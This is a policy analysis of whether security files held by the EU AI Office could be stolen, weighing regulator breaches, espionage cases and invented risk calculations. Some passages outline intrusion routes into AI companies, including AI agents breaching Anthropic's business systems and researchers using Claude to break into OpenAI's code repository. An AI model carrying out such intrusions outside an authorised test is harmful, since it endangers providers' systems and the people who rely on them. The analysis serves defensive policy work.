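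Some of the techniques it describes would suit someone trying to steal a security file. For example, a Chinese group called Mustang Panda sent diplomats a fake agenda for a European Commission meeting that infected their devices when they opened it. Other attackers placed themselves between a user and a genuine login page, then took over the session once the user had signed in. This defeats many kinds of two-factor login, and CERT-EU says it worked against EU bodies in some cases. EU SEND also relies on two-factor login.

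### Phones

The spyware case is the clearest known attempt to spy on the Commission itself. In November 2021, Apple warned Didier Reynders, then the EU's justice commissioner, that state-sponsored attackers might have targeted his iPhone. Reuters reported in April 2022 that at least four other Commission staff had also been targets.

The Commission examined its officials' phones. In a letter Reuters reported that July, it said it had found signs of compromise on some devices but couldn't attribute them to anyone with certainty. NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the spyware Pegasus, denied that its products were involved. It isn't publicly known what the attackers read, if anything.

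Officials' phones seldom hold a whole Model Report, but they can hold messages about one. If two officials discuss an unrepaired fault by text message, spyware on either phone can copy the exchange before any encryption applies. It can also turn on the microphone during a meeting. This is a practical reason for the rule that phones must stay outside when officials discuss information classified EU CONFIDENTIAL or above. The rule doesn't cover discussions of unclassified security files, and outsiders may have had the phone numbers of some Commission staff since January 2026.

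### People

A spy can also persuade an insider to hand over files. In September 2025, a court in Dresden sentenced Jian Guo, a former aide to the German member of the European Parliament Maximilian Krah, to four years and nine months in prison for spying for China. He had collected more than 500 documents through his work at the Parliament, some of them sensitive, and did not need to break into a computer because aides have a login.

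It is relatively easy to place an agent in the Parliament because each member hires their own assistants. The Commission recruits most of its permanent staff through competitions, which takes far longer. But the AI Office is hiring quickly and wants people with technical experience. A foreign service could encourage a suitable engineer to apply, or approach one who already works there.

Attempts to recruit Commission staff can also come from an EU member state. In October 2025, the Hungarian investigative site Direkt36 and several partner newspapers reported that Hungarian intelligence officers working in Brussels under diplomatic cover had tried to recruit Hungarians on the Commission's staff between 2012 and 2018. The Commission set up an internal group to investigate the reports.

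This case exposes a gap in the vetting for classified information. An official's home country carries out the background check, and it would be unlikely to warn the Commission about someone secretly working for its own intelligence service. Vetting might stop a Hungarian official recruited by Russia, but not one recruited by Hungary. Several member states want a leading AI company of their own, so a security file could interest them too, though stealing from an American provider through the Commission would be reckless for an EU government.

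Theft by human sources is also the hardest kind to detect. An official who opens a file they are entitled to read sets off no alarm. They can memorise a sentence such as "the maintenance account needs no second approval" and repeat it in conversation. Encrypted platforms would not prevent this, so the best protection is to let fewer people read the file.

### Rules for the Commission's own security

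Until recently, each EU institution mostly decided for itself how well to protect its computers. In a March 2022 audit, the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending and management, concluded that EU bodies' preparedness was "not commensurate with the threats". Significant incidents had increased more than tenfold between 2018 and 2021, and only 58 percent of the bodies had an IT security strategy or plan endorsed by senior management. These findings cover EU bodies as a group, including many small agencies, so they may be unfair to the Commission. But the auditors also warned that the bodies are closely connected and that a weakness in one can expose others.

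The auditors called for binding rules, and the EU adopted them in December 2023 as Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841. It required every EU institution and agency to do four things by fixed dates:

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2025 | Set up a framework for managing cybersecurity risks |
| 8 July 2025 | Assess how mature its cybersecurity is, and repeat this at least every two years |
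| 8 September 2025 | Take measures against the risks it has found |
| 8 January 2026 | Approve a cybersecurity plan |

All three of the Commission's 2026 breaches came after the last of these dates. A plan approved in January can't have changed much by the end of that month, so the breaches don't show that the Regulation has failed. Still, a provider shouldn't treat the existence of the rules as proof of good security. The Commission's assessment of its own cybersecurity maturity would be better evidence, but the Regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish it.

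A joint board of the EU institutions monitors compliance. It can issue warnings and recommend audits, but it can't impose fines. The Commission, which holds the descriptions of AI providers' security, therefore faces weaker penalties for inadequate security than the providers, which risk heavy fines.

The Regulation also gives CERT-EU its current powers. CERT-EU collects information on threats, warns EU bodies about flaws and helps them respond to attacks. Under Article 21, an EU body must notify CERT-EU within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. It must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. Articles 17 and 20 let CERT-EU and the EU bodies exchange information about attacks with national authorities and each other, so that when one agency is attacked, the others can guard against the same method.

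In March 2026 the reporting system worked as intended. The alerts came on 24 March, and CERT-EU knew on 25 March and could help with the investigation. But the 24-hour reporting period starts only when somebody notices the attack, so a spy who goes undetected for two years triggers no duty to report during that time. The report also goes to CERT-EU, so a company whose documents were on the compromised system can't count on hearing anything within a day. After the March breach, the Commission began talking directly to the affected hosting clients on 31 March, three days after the gang had put their data online.

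Apart from one provision, the Regulation does not apply to computer systems that handle EU classified information, which must follow the stricter accreditation rules. How the AI Office marks a security file therefore also determines which set of rules protects it.

It is hard to tell whether EU bodies have become more secure since the audit. CERT-EU dealt with nine significant incidents in 2025, down from 15 in 2024, but it says the reason for the drop is unclear and that it does not read it as a sign of fewer threats or better defences. In seven of the nine cases, the attackers exploited a flaw in software or equipment. In another, they came in through a service provider. In the last, CERT-EU could not find out how they had got in.

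### What the record proves about the AI Office's files

Outsiders broke into Commission systems more than once in 2026, by different routes, but these breaches don't prove that they can reach the place where the AI Office keeps security files. The systems known to be affected managed phones, hosted websites, ran staff services and offered online courses. No public account mentions the AI Office's files or EU SEND.

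The value of this distance depends on how well the Commission separates its systems. If the AI Office's files are on a network that an administrator of the personnel systems can't enter, the October attack may have posed little danger to them. If the same administrator accounts control both, an intruder who reached the payroll could have reached the files. The Commission hasn't said which is closer to the truth. It has good reasons not to publish a map of its network, but it could tell providers in confidence.

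If the thief were an extortionist, the absence of a reported theft would be reassuring. Suppose extortionists have stolen security files from 20 out of 100 regulators, and 19 of those thefts have become public. That leaves 81 regulators with no reported theft, and extortionists have the files of only one of them, or about 1 percent.

Now suppose that spies have robbed the same 20, and that only one in ten such thefts becomes public. Two thefts become known, leaving 98 regulators with no known theft, of which 18 have been robbed. The chance that a regulator with no known theft has been robbed is therefore about 18 percent, down only slightly from 20 percent. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever most spying stays secret for the period in question.

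That period has been short for the AI Office. Providers' duties began in August 2025, so the Office can't have held security files under the Act for more than about 16 months. The spies in the diplomatic network went unnoticed for about three years, and those in Moscow for about two. If an equally careful intruder had entered the AI Office's systems on the day the duties began, the theft might not be discovered until between August 2027 and August 2028. By then EU SEND's security logs would probably be gone, which would make the theft harder to investigate.

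The October investigation could produce better evidence much sooner. If the investigators check the systems that hold the AI Office's files and find complete logs with no unexplained access, that would be much stronger evidence against a breach than the absence of news reports about one. The investigation would still miss an official who lawfully reads a page and repeats it to a foreign contact.

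## Estimating what a stolen file would add to the risk

A stolen security file endangers a provider's model weights only if it gives the thief a better chance of copying them. If the thief's chance is 10 percent with or without the file, the theft embarrasses the Commission but doesn't make the weights less safe. No one seems to have published an estimate of how much a stolen file would raise that chance for any AI provider. The closest evidence comes from break-ins at two other regulators that held companies' secrets, and from recent intrusions at AI companies.

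### The security plans of American chemical plants

Until July 2023, US law required plants with dangerous chemicals to tell the government how they kept terrorists out. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) collected their answers in an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. The law then lapsed, but the system was still running when an intruder attacked it in January 2024.

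In a letter, CISA (2024) told the companies that the intruder got in through a remote-access device made by Ivanti, whose software has also been linked to the Commission's phone breach in 2026. The intruder installed a *webshell*, a small program that takes commands over the internet, and returned to it several times over two days. The intrusion began on 23 January, and CISA noticed it on 26 January and took the system offline.

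The documents in the system resembled an AI provider's security file quite closely. Site security plans described the protections a plant had or planned. Vulnerability assessments could mention untrained staff or a lack of resources. The system also held personal details of employees and visitors, which the plants had submitted for terrorism checks. The oldest filings dated from 2007.

CISA found no sign that the intruder got beyond the Ivanti device or copied any data. CISA had encrypted everything in the system, and the kind of access the intruder had didn't include the keys. CISA didn't name the attacker, though CPO Magazine noted that Chinese state hackers had been exploiting the same Ivanti flaws since that January. No public account appears to trace a later attack on a chemical plant to the intrusion.

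That is what one would expect if the encryption worked, so the case provides little evidence of how much a stolen plan is worth. It is better evidence about regulators' security, because an agency that specialises in cybersecurity had an intruder at the edge of this system for up to three days, and encryption was probably what protected the plans.

The companies also waited a long time for details. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* notes that the outlet first reported the incident in March. CISA's letter is dated 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion. A thief with a list of unrepaired faults could have used it for most of that time.

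### The vaccine documents

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the EU. In December 2020, while it was reviewing the first Covid-19 vaccines, it announced that it had been hacked. According to DutchNews' *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020), the agency had noticed a staff account logging in at odd hours, which turned out to be how the hackers were getting in.

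The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant later reported that two states had broken in separately. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, Chinese spies got in through a German university in the first half of 2020. Russian intruders exploited flaws in EMA's two-step login later that year and had access for more than a month. These details come from anonymous sources, and EMA had not named any culprits when the story appeared.

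This time the thieves did get documents. EMA said the breach affected only one IT application, but that application held documents belonging to several companies. In January 2021 EMA confirmed that some of the documents had appeared online.

There seems to be no public report of a later attack on a vaccine company traced to these documents. But the documents were valuable in themselves. According to Engadget, the Russian intruders wanted to know which countries were buying the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine and how much they were buying. They could use that information without attacking Pfizer. A security file is worth stealing only as a step towards something else, so a spy has less reason to go after it.

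Attackers in 2020 targeted vaccine developers as well as the regulator. SecurityWeek reported that Britain had accused Kremlin-linked hackers that July of targeting vaccine laboratories, and that other hackers had tried to break into Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and AstraZeneca. A state that wants model weights would probably also try several routes at once. In that case, the Commission's copy gives the attacker an opportunity beyond those the provider already has to defend against.

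The Dutch Ministry of Health's paper *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet* reports that EMA found someone had altered some of the leaked emails in a way that could damage trust in vaccines. (According to its title, Dutch trust had held up so far.) Someone who publishes a stolen security file could likewise add an invented weakness, and the provider might find it hard to refute the forgery without showing the genuine page.

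### Ways in that need no file

A stolen file may add little to the risk because attackers have many other routes, through a provider's suppliers, its own network and its staff. Recent incidents at AI companies have involved each of these.

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and administration, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems but said the startup never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights.

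The 12-hour figure may make Anthropic's defences look weaker than they were. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. The two companies disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed all its testing. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post and thought the problem was real. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) reports that he called the risk from connecting outside applications a huge problem for everyone.

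OpenAI had a worse breach a few months earlier. Three researchers at the startup Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's internal code repository, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*. They started with OpenAI's public user forum, which processed uploaded images with a program that had a known flaw. A fix for the flaw had existed for about a year, but the forum's software didn't include it. The researchers then found a mistake in the login system that the forum shared with OpenAI's internal tools, and took over an employee's account. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the repository contained the company's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it. (Deutscher dates the break-in to June, but the researchers themselves, quoted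 in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), give 25 July.)

People are also part of the risk. On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

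The engineer faces one charge, intercepting spoken communications, and pleaded not guilty in November (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). The trial starts on 20 January (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). It is unknown whether a foreign state was involved. The defence said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation might not be over.

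In an earlier case, a US grand jury indicted a Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. An employee in that position doesn't need a description written for the AI Office, because they can look at the systems directly.

These incidents are good evidence that a capable attacker can get inside an AI company without a stolen security file. They are weaker evidence that the attacker could then reach the model weights, since nobody has reported that Cathedral, Hacktron or the OpenAI engineer did. Getting from an employee's account to the servers that store the weights is a separate problem, which the most sensitive pages of a security file would help an attacker solve.

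Even there, an intruder who can read the chat services where engineers discuss faults, or the code repositories where they record repairs, may find newer and more detailed information than the Commission has. The main advantage of stealing from the Commission may be that the provider doesn't notice. Anthropic's monitoring detected Cathedral within a day, but it can't detect someone reading Anthropic's documents in Brussels.

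### One break-in, several rivals

A spy who breaks into the AI Office could learn about Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several of their competitors at once, rather than about a single company. The Medicines Agency breach also exposed competitors together, on a smaller scale. Pfizer and BioNTech, which made a vaccine together, and their rival Moderna all learned that the intruders had accessed documents about their products, according to The Hill's *European agency says hackers leaked stolen COVID-19 vaccine data*.

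A spy who has several providers' files can look for the weakest target. Suppose that six of seven providers have closed every easy route to their weights and the seventh has one storage cluster that nobody monitors. A spy who picks a provider at random has a one-in-seven chance of starting with the seventh, and every failed attempt risks discovery. The files would let the spy start there. The files of providers that signed the Code of Practice are fairly easy to compare because the Code requires all of them to report on the same points.

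The files are also likely to be accurate, because the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. An attacker's own survey of a network is much less reliable, because defenders often set up decoys, such as an empty server labelled as weight storage, and treat anyone who touches one as an intruder. An attacker can't easily tell the decoy from the real server, but a truthful account of where the weights are would identify the real one.

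Storing all the files in one place makes it less likely that any file is stolen but far more likely that all of them are, so whether it is worse depends on which loss one fears more. Suppose seven offices each hold one provider's file, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of losing it in a given year. The chance that at least one file is stolen is then about 30 percent, while the chance that all seven are stolen is less than one in a billion. If a single office with the same 5 percent risk holds all seven files and one break-in exposes everything, both chances are 5 percent.

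In practice the 5 percent wouldn't stay the same, because a foreign intelligence service would put more effort into stealing seven files than one. The comparison also assumes that one break-in exposes everything. The AI Office could encrypt each provider's file with a different key and give different officials access to each. Then a spy with one official's account might get only one or two files.

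### AI tools that survey networks themselves

Hackers used to spend much of their time finding out what was on a network, but AI agents now do much of this work. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of an operation, including scanning networks and searching internal systems (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If an agent can map a network in an afternoon, attackers have less reason to steal a file that describes it.

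The OpenAI break-in gives a rough idea of how much time a missing detail adds to an attack. Hacktron's researchers first built their attack against a copy of the forum software on their own machines, using Claude Opus 4.8. It worked there but failed against the real forum, which had an extra safeguard called ASLR. ASLR puts a program's data at random places in memory, so an attacker can't predict where anything is. A document listing the forum's safeguards might have warned them, but it would have saved them only about a day, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day and it quickly found a way around ASLR.

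The same story also shows how a stolen file could become more useful. An attacker who knows which products a provider runs, and how it has set them up, can build a more accurate copy of its network and let AI agents practise on it thousands of times. None of this happens on the real network, so it can't set off the provider's alarms. The attacker then needs only a few rehearsed steps there and can skip a scan that might well have been noticed.

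The added risk also depends on how quickly an attacker can use the file. A description of a fault that the provider will repair in 30 days is useless to an attacker who needs three months to prepare, but it is useful for 29 of those days if an AI agent can prepare the attack in 12 hours. The parts of a security file that go out of date fastest are therefore considerably more dangerous than they were a few years ago.

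A scan also won't reveal which engineer approves access to the weights, what the provider plans to install next spring, or how much data can leave a server before it triggers an alarm. AI tools therefore probably reduce the value of pages about network layout and increase the value of pages about alarms, people and unfixed faults.

### An invented calculation

Some numbers help to show when the added risk is worth worrying about. All the figures in this example are invented.

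Suppose that someone has a 10 percent chance of stealing a provider's weights in a given year without the security file, and a 14 percent chance with it. The file therefore adds 4 percentage points. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that the attacker gets the file from the Commission. The overall chance of weight theft is then:

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 14% = 10.2%

Giving the Commission the file adds 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk, or one extra theft every 500 years. A shorter way to get the same answer is to multiply the 5% chance that the file is stolen by the 4 percentage points a stolen file adds to the risk (0.05 × 4 = 0.2).

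Disclosure can also make the weights safer, because officials who read the file may notice a weakness and make the provider repair it. The repair would protect against every attacker, including those who never see the file. Suppose this review cuts the chance of weight theft from 10 to 9 percent, while the possibility that the file is stolen adds 0.2 percentage points. The chance of weight theft would then be 9.2 percent, lower than without disclosure.

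Disclosure stops reducing overall risk when the expected risk from theft reaches 1 point. If a stolen file would add 4 points, that happens at a 25 percent chance of theft, because 0.25 × 4 = 1. Below 25 percent, the provider is better off with a supervisor that sometimes loses files than with no supervisor.

In a much worse case, the Commission would have a 30 percent chance of losing the file, and a stolen file would add 20 points to the chance of weight theft. The added risk would be 0.30 × 20 = 6 points. The review would lower the risk by 1 point, so disclosure would raise the chance of weight theft from 10 percent to 15 percent.

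| Chance that the file is stolen | File adds 1 point | File adds 4 points | File adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 6 |

The table gives the added risk in percentage points. If the review lowers the risk by 1 point, disclosure lowers the overall risk wherever the figure in the table is below 1. If a stolen file would add 20 points, a 5 percent chance of theft cancels the benefit. How much the file would help an attacker therefore matters as much as how well the Commission protects it. The provider and the AI Office have more control over how much it would help, because they decide what goes into it.

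Both sides of the calculation are in the same unit, the chance of weight theft, so nobody has to estimate how many billions a stolen model would cost. But the calculation leaves out other harms, such as a foreign service approaching staff named in the file.

The example also simplifies in ways that could change the answer:

- It assumes that a stolen file adds 4 points both before and after the review. If the review instead left the attacker's chance with the file at 14 percent, the file would add 5 points to the new 9 percent, and the break-even point would fall from 25 to 20 percent.
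- It treats each year separately. If the information in the file stays useful for two years, and the chance of theft is 5 percent in each, the attacker has about a 10 percent chance of holding a useful copy. That roughly doubles the added risk.
- It uses one average attacker. Anyone able to rob the Commission unnoticed is probably better than average at robbing providers too, so both the 10 and the 14 percent may be too low for the spy who actually has the file.

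A break-in at the AI Office can endanger seven providers at once, but the Office's reviews also protect all seven, so the harm and the benefit are both multiplied by seven. Keeping the providers' files in one place raises the harm relative to the benefit only if it makes the Commission a more attractive target or lets a spy pick out the weakest provider.

### Which of these numbers anyone could know

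The chance that someone steals the file can't be measured from the Commission's record, because the AI Office has held such files for too short a time and a good spy's theft goes undetected. Security experts could examine the Office's systems and give an informed estimate, but one competent team might easily estimate 2 percent and another 20 percent.

The chance that someone steals the weights without having the file has the same problem. A provider that has never detected a theft may have missed one.

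The benefit of the review is perhaps the hardest to establish. All the leading providers on the EU market are under the same supervisor, so there is no comparison group. Suppose the AI Office cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 to 9 percent at each of seven providers. That prevents 0.07 thefts a year, or one every 14 years. By then the models, defences and attackers would all be very different. The Office could count the weaknesses it has made providers repair, but it wouldn't know which ones attackers would have used.

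In this estimate, experiments can measure only how much the file helps an attacker. A provider could build a replica of part of its network with fake model weights inside, give the security file to half of the attackers and compare how often each half reaches the weights. To tell a 10 percent success rate from a 14 percent one with reasonable confidence, it would need about 1,000 attempts in each group. That was infeasible when each attempt took a team of people several weeks, but AI agents could make all 2,000. The result wouldn't cover bribed employees or anything else that the replica leaves out. The provider could also repeat the test without the most sensitive pages to see how much of the attacker's advantage comes from them.

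## How fear of a leak leads providers to disclose less

A provider may keep its security file vague because a spy could read it, or because an official at the AI Office could read it and ask for an expensive fix. The file could look the same in either case, so the official has to work out the provider's reason.

### What the provider stands to lose

If someone steals a provider's weights, the provider loses part of its lead over competitors, and everyone else is exposed to the risks of a powerful model that nobody supervises. A good review by the AI Office benefits both by making theft less likely, but only the provider pays to fix the weaknesses the review finds.

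This example uses invented figures to show how this affects the provider's choice. Suppose a theft would cost the provider €2 billion and everyone else €8 billion. As in the earlier calculation, the review lowers the yearly chance of theft by 1 percentage point, while the possibility of a leak raises it by 0.2 points. The repairs cost €30 million.

| Yearly effect of full disclosure | Provider | Everyone else |
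|---|---|---|
| Review makes theft less likely | +€20 million | +€80 million |
| Possible leak makes theft more likely | −€4 million | −€16 million |
| Repairs | −€30 million | 0 |
| Total | −€14 million | +€64 million |

Full disclosure is worth €50 million to society as a whole, but the provider loses €14 million, so it would rather send a file too vague to review. Only €4 million of that loss comes from leaks, so the provider would still be €10 million better off disclosing little even if the Commission's computers were perfectly secure.

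The result depends on the figures. If a theft would cost the provider itself €5 billion, full disclosure would leave it €10 million better off, because the review would be worth more to it than the repairs cost. The leading providers may well be in this position, since so much of their value depends on their best models.

The people who write the file have a stronger incentive than the company to leave details out. Colleagues will remember who wrote a leaked page that led to a theft, but probably nobody will ever connect a vague page to a weakness that an official would otherwise have caught. An engineer who is unsure about a paragraph will therefore tend to delete it.

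### Ways to say less

The Code of Practice stops signatories from blacking out most of what they send, but they have other ways to keep details out of the file:

| What the provider does | When it is allowed |
|---|---|
| Describes aims instead of settings ("we restrict access to the weights") | In a Model Report, if it still explains how its measures meet the Security Goal |
| Delays | Within the Code's deadlines, or with an extension from the AI Office |
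| Explains a weakness by phone or in a meeting | In addition to the required documents, but not in place of them |
| Asks outside testers for a spoken report | Usually, because the Code requires only reports that are available |
| Cites national security law | Only if such a law really forbids the disclosure |
| Leaves out a known weakness | Almost never, if the Commission has asked about it |

Reporting security findings orally may be the most damaging lawful way to disclose less, because it also leaves the provider's own engineers without a written record. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers for American companies often discourage investigators from writing a full report after a break-in, because an opponent in court might obtain it. Fear of a leak from the AI Office would give providers another reason to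 discourage written reports.

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) left out key performance indicators, which are fixed measures of how well a commitment is being met, and told readers not to expect them in the final version. They strengthened the reporting commitments instead. This also makes it easier for providers to be vague, because a written description leaves more room for vagueness than a number on a form.

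### Fines for incomplete answers

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" ignores a formal request or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A careless omission can therefore lead to a fine. The maximum is 3 percent of yearly turnover, which is €600 million for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion.

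In the invented example, the provider saves €14 million a year by being vague. If it expected the maximum fine every time it was caught, a 2.3 percent chance of getting caught would cancel the saving. But the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, so the maximum is unlikely for one vague answer. With a fine of €50 million, the chance of getting caught would have to be 28 percent to cancel the saving.

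It would be hard to reach 28 percent for omissions, because officials rarely learn about a weakness that a provider has kept from them. They might discover it through a whistleblower, a break-in or their own testing of the model.

The fine for incomplete information also might not apply to a vague Model Report that a provider submits under the Code, because the article mentions such information in the same clause as formal requests. The Commission would then have to argue that the provider had broken an underlying duty, such as the duty to secure the model. It can avoid this problem by sending a formal request with a precise question, such as "How many accounts can read the weights without a second person's approval?" That question is hard to answer vaguely, and a false number would clearly be incorrect information.

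Omitting information can also cause problems for a provider later. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, a provider's response to preliminary findings must be correct and complete, and the Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete information.

### American banks and their hacked regulator

The best evidence of how companies treat a supervisor after a breach exposes their secrets comes from American banking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 US banks, including most of the largest. In a letter, the OCC (2025) told the banks' chief executives that an intruder had used a service account with administrator privileges to read its staff's emails and attachments. Microsoft noticed the unusual activity on 11 February 2025, and the OCC confirmed the next day that it was unauthorised.

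The intruder had been reading OCC emails for about 21 months, since May 2023. Banking Dive reported that more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails were compromised, and the mailboxes included those of senior deputy comptrollers. Banks send the OCC material similar to an AI provider's security file. It includes reports on cybersecurity protections and vulnerability assessments, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). As of April 2025, the OCC had not told the banks whether the intruder had obtained any of these reports or assessments.

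The banks also had reason to distrust the OCC's reassurances. In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC (2025) reported "a limited number of affected email accounts" and said it saw no indication of any impact on the financial sector. Six weeks later, the OCC (2025) told Congress that the intruder had accessed highly sensitive information about banks' finances, and its acting head admitted to "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". Some banks learned from the press how bad the breach was. The European Commission's early statements about the October 2026 attack on it may prove accurate, but a provider that remembers the OCC breach would wait before relying on them.

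JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) reportedly stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically. Bank of America did too, according to The Wall Street Journal. The reports came from unnamed sources, and none of the three banks confirmed them publicly.

Citigroup kept sharing information with the OCC. Robertson and colleagues noted that the OCC was supervising it more tightly than its peers because of an earlier enforcement order, which might suggest that a company already in trouble is afraid to withhold information. But a source told Banking Dive that Citigroup had never sent classified information by email, so it may have had less to stop sending.

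The press accounts don't identify which documents the banks withheld. The OCC said that its on-site examiners still had access to bank information, so the pause mainly changed how examiners got the information. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called the pause "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, disagreed, telling Sagalow (2025) that the banks' position wasn't crazy, since they also owed confidentiality to others, and that paper or flash drives could replace email, though less efficiently.

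The banks' trade associations described the aftermath in *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)* (2025), from SIFMA, which represents securities firms. While many firms were disconnected from the OCC, some examiners still expected them to send sensitive data through the usual channels. In June 2025 firms were still working on reconnecting, and the associations warned that forcing them to reconnect early could make them break their own rules on risky suppliers. No end date for the pause seems to be public.

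The banks had another reason to worry in February 2026, when a well-meaning researcher found a flaw that affected both BankNet, the portal through which banks send documents to the OCC, and the OCC's system for transferring large files. The OCC had ordered outside reviews of both systems in April 2025. It fixed the flaw within a day of the report, suspended the systems and checked months of logs, and found that nobody else had got in and no data had been taken out (OCC, 2026).

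The regulators changed their approach in July 2026. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) lets banks point out documents they consider highly sensitive, such as detailed penetration test results. Examiners may then read these on the bank's premises or systems, or accept a summary. The regulators also promised to tell banks about a leak within 72 hours of establishing whom it affected. But examiners decide how they review the documents, and can still take a copy if they need one for the record and their superiors approve. The regulators stressed in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) that they would have access to the information throughout an examination.

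The American Bankers Association was "encouraged", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). SIFMA wanted more, arguing in *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) that penetration test results and detailed network diagrams should not leave the firm at all, and that banks should share other security information through oral briefings wherever possible. It also reported that some institutions already "choose not to share" some security information, but didn't say how many or whether they had started withholding it before the breach.

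This case shows that large, heavily regulated companies will limit what they send to a supervisor that has been hacked. But the banks reacted only once they had news of the breach. They sent material to the OCC for 21 months while an intruder was reading its email, and by the time they stopped, the OCC had already shut the intruder out. An AI provider may make the same mistake, trusting the Commission with documents while a spy has access and withholding them after the spy has gone.

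A similar pause would do more harm in Brussels. The OCC could rely on examiners already inside the banks, but the AI Office doesn't seem to have permanent staff at providers. If a provider stopped uploading documents, officials might see nothing until they arranged a visit or obtained access to the model.

### The dispute over unpatched flaws

EU legislators have dealt with this fear before, in the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices. In 2022 the Commission proposed requiring manufacturers to tell ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about any flaw that attackers were already exploiting. They would have to do so within 24 hours and include details of the flaw, even if they had no fix yet.

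In October 2023, more than 50 cybersecurity specialists signed an open letter objecting to a duty on manufacturers to report unfixed flaws early. They warned that dozens of government agencies could gain access to a continuously updated database of these flaws, which would tempt hackers and which governments might use for spying. They also feared that early reporting would discourage researchers from telling manufacturers about flaws. They wanted legislators to drop the duty, or to let manufacturers report within 72 hours of making a fix public.

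The legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but changed what has to arrive by then. Under the final law, adopted in 2024, the process works as follows:

1. Within 24 hours, the manufacturer sends an early warning with very little technical content.
2. Within 72 hours, it adds general information about the flaw and the attack, and says how sensitive it considers this information.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it sends the full description.

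The reports go to ENISA and to a national response team at the same time. The national team can delay passing a report on to other countries if spreading it would be dangerous. In particularly exceptional cases, ENISA at first receives only an outline.

This was a sensible compromise, and it answered the strongest part of the objection, since the details most useful to an attacker normally arrive after a fix exists. The reporting system was still a target, because someone who broke into it would learn which products had an unfixed flaw and roughly what kind.

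The AI Office could use the same sequence for weaknesses in a provider's defences. The case for delaying the details is stronger there, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, while a security file may describe a weakness that no attacker has found.

### What AI providers have said

No AI provider appears to have said publicly that it tells the AI Office less because it fears a leak. The evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns complaints about things other than leaks.

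The Code's drafters had many chances to hear such a complaint. They received 427 submissions in the first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, and held separate workshops with providers. None of the seven drafting principles set out by Oliver and colleagues addresses the risk that the AI Office might lose the documents. The drafters did consider that providers might try to avoid the rules, since under the principles measures should withstand attempts at circumvention.

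The public arguments over signing were mostly about issues other than leaks. When Meta refused in July 2025, it complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow down AI in Europe. Google's warning comes closest to a fear of leaks, although a company can worry about exposing trade secrets for reasons other than espionage.

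xAI's decision to sign only the safety and security chapter is more informative, because that chapter produces the security file. If xAI had been seriously worried about a theft from the Commission, this would have been an odd chapter to accept.

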